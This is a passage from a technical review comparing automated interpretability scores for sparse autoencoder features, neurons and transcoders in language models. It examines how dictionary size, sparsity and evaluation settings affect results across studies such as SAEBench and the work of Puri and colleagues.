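Neurons are active on far more tokens than autoencoder features are, which could put neurons at a disadvantage in the comparison. Paulo and colleagues therefore counted a neuron as active on a token only if it was among the 32 or 256 most active neurons there. Even with the limit of 32, neurons had median fuzzing scores of only 0.62 on Gemma and 0.55 on Llama, compared with 0.51 for random explanations.

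*SAEBench* found the same order with a very different setup. It used GPT-4o mini to both write and score the explanations, with mostly top examples and much shorter tests. Autoencoders from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection for the Gemma 2 models, scored well above neurons, the raw residual stream and principal components (the directions along which activity varies most).

Puri and colleagues come closest to properly testing whether settings change this ranking, because they varied the prompt for both neurons and autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B. The table gives the average feature score minus the average neuron score.

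| Explainer's prompt | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked tokens, 5 examples | −0.07 | +0.05 | +0.08 |
| Marked tokens, 15 examples | −0.10 | +0.04 | +0.08 |
| Marked tokens, 50 examples | −0.09 | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Activation values, no marks | −0.08 | +0.04 | +0.08 |

The ranking changed with the score but never with the prompt. Features scored higher than neurons on responsiveness and purity, while neurons scored higher on clarity, which measures whether texts written from the description activate the unit.

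Sparsity may explain part of the neurons' lead on clarity. Suppose a feature is inactive on all ordinary texts, and a share $h$ of the texts written from its description activate it. The other written texts tie with the ordinary ones at zero, so

$$\text{AUC}=h+\frac{1-h}{2},\qquad \text{clarity}=2\,\text{AUC}-1=h$$

A text that nearly fits a feature therefore gets no credit. A neuron usually has some activation on every text, so a text that nearly fits it can still rank above most ordinary ones. One feature in the study was described as being about the token "self" in object-oriented programming, but it was active on only some uses of "self". It scored 0.93 on responsiveness and 0.81 on purity, but low on clarity.

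The choice of layer may also have favored neurons. Puri and colleagues compared neurons with autoencoder features only at layer 20, where neurons had a clarity of 0.67. Neurons scored lower at layers 3, 12 and 25, with 0.60, 0.44 and 0.59. Without autoencoder scores for those layers, it is unclear whether the neurons' lead would hold there.

Features scored about 0.17 on faithfulness, compared with 0.01 for neurons, but the intervention was probably much stronger for features. The researchers multiplied a neuron's current activation by factors of up to 50, while for features they multiplied the highest activation found in the data.

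Autoencoder features do better than neurons in tests of whether a description fits the texts that activate a unit. That result has held across different explainers, scorers, sampling schemes and numbers of test texts. The evidence is mixed on whether descriptions of autoencoder features are precise enough for writing new texts that activate the features.

### Does a larger dictionary score higher?

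An autoencoder's dictionary is its full set of features. Paulo and colleagues found that the larger of two dictionaries scored higher. *SAEBench* found the same in its own autoencoders with 4,000 to 65,000 features, and in Gemma Scope autoencoders with 16,000 to about a million. But Puri and colleagues found that their larger autoencoder scored lower on all four measures, both with their own descriptions and with Neuronpedia's.

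| Descriptions | Features | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puri and colleagues | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Puri and colleagues | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

The model, layer, judge and choice of examples are unlikely to explain the disagreement between *SAEBench* and Puri and colleagues. Both tested Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, at layers 19 and 20 respectively. Both used GPT-4o mini as the judge and explained features mainly from strong activations.

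The number of active features per token is a more serious difference. Puri and colleagues' smaller autoencoder averaged 71, and the larger one averaged 114. *SAEBench* compares sizes at similar levels of sparsity and reports that fewer active features often help interpretability. Some of the drop Puri and colleagues found could therefore come from lower sparsity. In Paulo and colleagues' study, the averages for the two sizes were much closer, at about 39 and 43 over all layers.

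The scores also measure different things. Detection measures whether the explanation fits a text, given whether that text activates the feature. Clarity measures how reliably texts that match the explanation activate the feature. The two scores can differ greatly for rare features.

Suppose 1% of texts mention a belt, and the explainer writes just "belt" for any feature that is active on some of them. A small autoencoder has one such feature, active on half of the belt texts. In a larger autoencoder, this feature has split into four, each active on an eighth of them. A perfect scorer accepts every belt text, so its hit rate is 1 in both cases. It wrongly accepts less than 1% of random inactive texts, so balanced accuracy is above 0.99 for both. But new texts about belts would activate the first feature half of the time and each of the four only an eighth of the time, so clarity would fall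 from 0.50 to about 0.13.

Puri and colleagues' results fit this account. Clarity fell the most, by 0.11 with their own descriptions and 0.14 with Neuronpedia's, while purity, which measures whether strong activations match the description, fell by only 0.03 and 0.04. They suggest that larger autoencoders divide concepts more finely, which would make a slightly wrong description more likely to miss the concept. Paulo and colleagues also warn that random inactive texts will become a weaker test as autoencoders grow.

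Two choices in Puri and colleagues' procedure may have lowered the larger autoencoder's scores further. They split their corpus into sentences, which removed line breaks. As a result, the explainer was given unrelated sentences for a feature that responds to new lines, and it described the feature as mathematical expressions and numerical values. They also refined their prompts on the smaller autoencoder, but this can't be the main cause of the lower scores, because the clarity scores of Neuronpedia's descriptions, which they did not tune, fell even more.

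There is also reason to doubt the size of the advantage that Paulo and colleagues found for larger dictionaries. Their test needs well over 100 active texts per feature. About 30% of the larger autoencoder's features were active no more than 200 times in their sample, compared with about 10% of the smaller one's, so the test probably left out many more of the larger autoencoder's features. If we treat the median fuzzing scores of 0.76 and 0.73 as averages and suppose that these shares were missing, the two complete dictionaries would be equal when the missing features score $x$ on average:

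$$0.7\times0.76+0.3x=0.9\times0.73+0.1x\quad\Rightarrow\quad x\approx0.63$$

Below that value the smaller dictionary would be ahead. Rare features might be harder to explain, or they might be easier because some respond to a single phrase. Chen's later run on the same two sizes did not reproduce the advantage on fuzzing either, but it was too imprecise to rule the advantage out.

Both sets of results can be right. A larger autoencoder may have features that are easier to recognise from a description but harder to describe precisely. To test this, researchers could score two autoencoders of different sizes but equal sparsity on both detection and clarity, using texts that don't activate the feature but resemble those that do.

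### Transcoders and autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds its own input, whereas a transcoder predicts a component's output from the component's input. Both do this through a small number of active features. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared the two on MLP layers and introduced a skip transcoder, which adds a direct linear path from input to output:

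$$f(x)=W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1x+b_1)+W_{\text{skip}}\,x+b_2$$

TopK keeps only the $k$ largest activations. The linear path handles the part of the layer's behavior that needs no sparse features. The table lists average scores, first for the autoencoder and then for the skip transcoder.

| Language model | $k$ | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 0.746 / 0.864 | 0.702 / 0.809 | 0.28 / 0.47 |
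| Pythia-160M | 64 | 0.718 / 0.869 | 0.672 / 0.811 | 0.30 / 0.42 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 0.784 / 0.895 | 0.727 / 0.838 | 0.35 / 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 0.772 / 0.857 | 0.717 / 0.794 | 0.34 / 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 0.805 / 0.846 | 0.758 / 0.796 | 0.35 / 0.44 |

Skip transcoders scored higher in all 15 comparisons. The gap on fuzzing ranged from 0.04 to 0.15, and with about 500 features in each group, even the smallest gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Ordinary transcoders did nearly as well as skip transcoders on Pythia-160M, scoring 0.854 on fuzzing at $k=32$, so the linear path was not the main reason for the advantage.

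The researchers used 40 stratified examples and Llama 3.1 70B in both roles throughout. Changing a setting would not affect the result if it raised all scores equally, but it would reverse the result on Gemma if it favored autoencoders by more than 0.04 on fuzzing. No one has tested whether any setting does this.

Explanations of transcoder features lost less accuracy on weakly active texts than explanations of autoencoder features did. A test that used only strongly active texts, as some do, would therefore probably show a smaller difference between the two. Some difference might remain, because the transcoder explanations also led to fewer false positives.

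This comparison is between transcoders and autoencoders trained on MLP outputs. In the earlier study by Paulo and colleagues, autoencoders trained on the residual stream scored slightly higher than those trained on MLP outputs, so a transcoder's advantage over residual stream autoencoders could be smaller. Part of the gap might also come from a difference in inputs, since a transcoder's features are computed from the MLP's input and the autoencoder's features from its output.

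### Settings in published comparisons

Most comparisons between autoencoders use a single setup. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) studies how features change when training starts from a different random seed. It follows the *SAEBench* procedure, with Qwen3-32B as both explainer and scorer. The table compares its settings with those of four other studies.

| Study | Texts for the explainer | Explainer; scorer | Test texts per feature | Settings varied in the comparison |
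|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAEBench* | 10 top, 5 favoring strong activations | GPT-4o mini for both | 2 top, 2 favoring strong activations, 10 random | None |
| Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose | 40 stratified | Llama 3.1 70B for both | 50 active, 50 inactive | None |
| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | 10 top, 5 favoring strong activations | Qwen3-32B for both | 2 top, 10 favoring strong activations, 2 random | None described |
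| Van der Ben and colleagues, comparison of architectures | 10 top | Gemini Flash for both | 10 active, 10 inactive | None |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | Up to 10 top, plus 5 per quarter | Qwen2.5 32B and Mistral Small 24B | Up to 50 active, 50 inactive | Roles exchanged; two kinds of inactive text |

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* describes its prompts as following the *SAEBench* defaults, but its numbers of random and weighted test texts are the reverse of those in *SAEBench*. This may be an error in the description. If it isn't, the two studies' scores are not comparable, because accuracy depends on the proportion of active texts. A scorer that accepts 70% of active texts and rejects 95% of inactive ones would have an accuracy of 0.88 with four active and ten inactive texts, but 0.74 with twelve active and two inactive. That difference is as large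 as the gap between neurons and autoencoders on Gemma.

Even the label "active" depends on a setting. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* describes the *SAEBench* procedure as cutting texts into windows of 21 tokens and setting the threshold for activity at 1% of the feature's highest activation in the top windows. Paulo and colleagues count any nonzero activation as active.

Differences between autoencoder architectures are often too small to survive a change of settings. *SAEBench* notes that automated interpretability scores often fail to separate architectures, and cites a 2024 Anthropic result in which most newer types performed about equally well, though better than the standard one. On Pythia, the largest difference Van der Ben and colleagues found was between Matryoshka and standard autoencoders on simulation, and it almost disappeared on fuzzing. A paper that reported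 only one of these scores could therefore mislead readers.

*SAEBench* recommends training each type of autoencoder at several levels of sparsity, because many scores depend strongly on the number of active features. A difference that appears at every level is less likely to be an accident of one pair of autoencoders. The same reasoning applies to explanation settings, but among these five studies only *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* varied them across the autoencoders it compared.

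### Scoring without explanations

Removing the explanation is one way to reduce the number of settings. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose argue that a feature can have a meaning that people recognise but can't easily put into a sentence, so they test whether an evaluator can recognise the pattern directly from examples.

In the intruder task, the evaluator tries to pick out the one text of five that doesn't activate the feature. The other four come from the same tenth of the feature's activation distribution, while the intruder activates other features. Marks surround the active tokens in the four texts and randomly chosen tokens in the intruder. A feature's score is the evaluator's accuracy averaged over all tenths, and guessing gives 20%.

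Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves on 56 features from four autoencoders of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. Their accuracy averaged 65% overall and 78% on the strongest activations. It was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven.

They then compared several automated scores with their own results on the same features.

| Automated score | Correlation with human intruder accuracy |
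|---|---|
| Intruder task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.50 |
| Similarity of example texts | 0.48 |

The comparison favors the intruder task because Claude and the humans both did that task. A fairer test would have people judge the features in some other way. With 56 features, the correlation of 0.84 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.74 to 0.90. The human scores are also noisy, since most features had only 10 to 20 human trials. For a feature with a true accuracy of 65%, the standard error would be between 11 and 15 percentage points. Two people's ratings of the same 40 features had a correlation of 0.87.

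Results still depend on the judge when there is no explainer. Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of only 27%, and its correlation with the human results was 0.64, compared with 0.77 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.83 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude also scored most features lower than the humans did. A study that used only the strongest texts would report higher scores.

The marks could also reveal the intruder, because its random marks may be more scattered than those on the active texts. Chen showed that this kind of cue can reveal the answers in a fuzzing test. Llama 8B's poor result suggests that a weak model can't easily use such a cue here, but a stronger one might.

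Paulo and Belrose did not use the intruder task to compare types of autoencoder, but it could help settle the dispute over dictionary size. If features of a larger autoencoder scored worse on clarity but equally well on the intruder task, they would be harder to describe but no less consistent. If they scored worse on both, they would be less consistent.

Two other methods also don't use a large language model as a judge. In one, Paulo and Belrose used a small model with 22 million parameters to test whether a feature's active texts resemble one another more than they resemble inactive texts. The test is very fast, but it performed close to chance except on the strongest tenth of activations, probably because the small model is not very sensitive to which tokens are active.

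Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, score autoencoders with a fixed set of contrasting story pairs. They report a rank correlation of over 0.7 with *SAEBench* results. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.7 means the two benchmarks put about three in four pairs of autoencoders in the same order.
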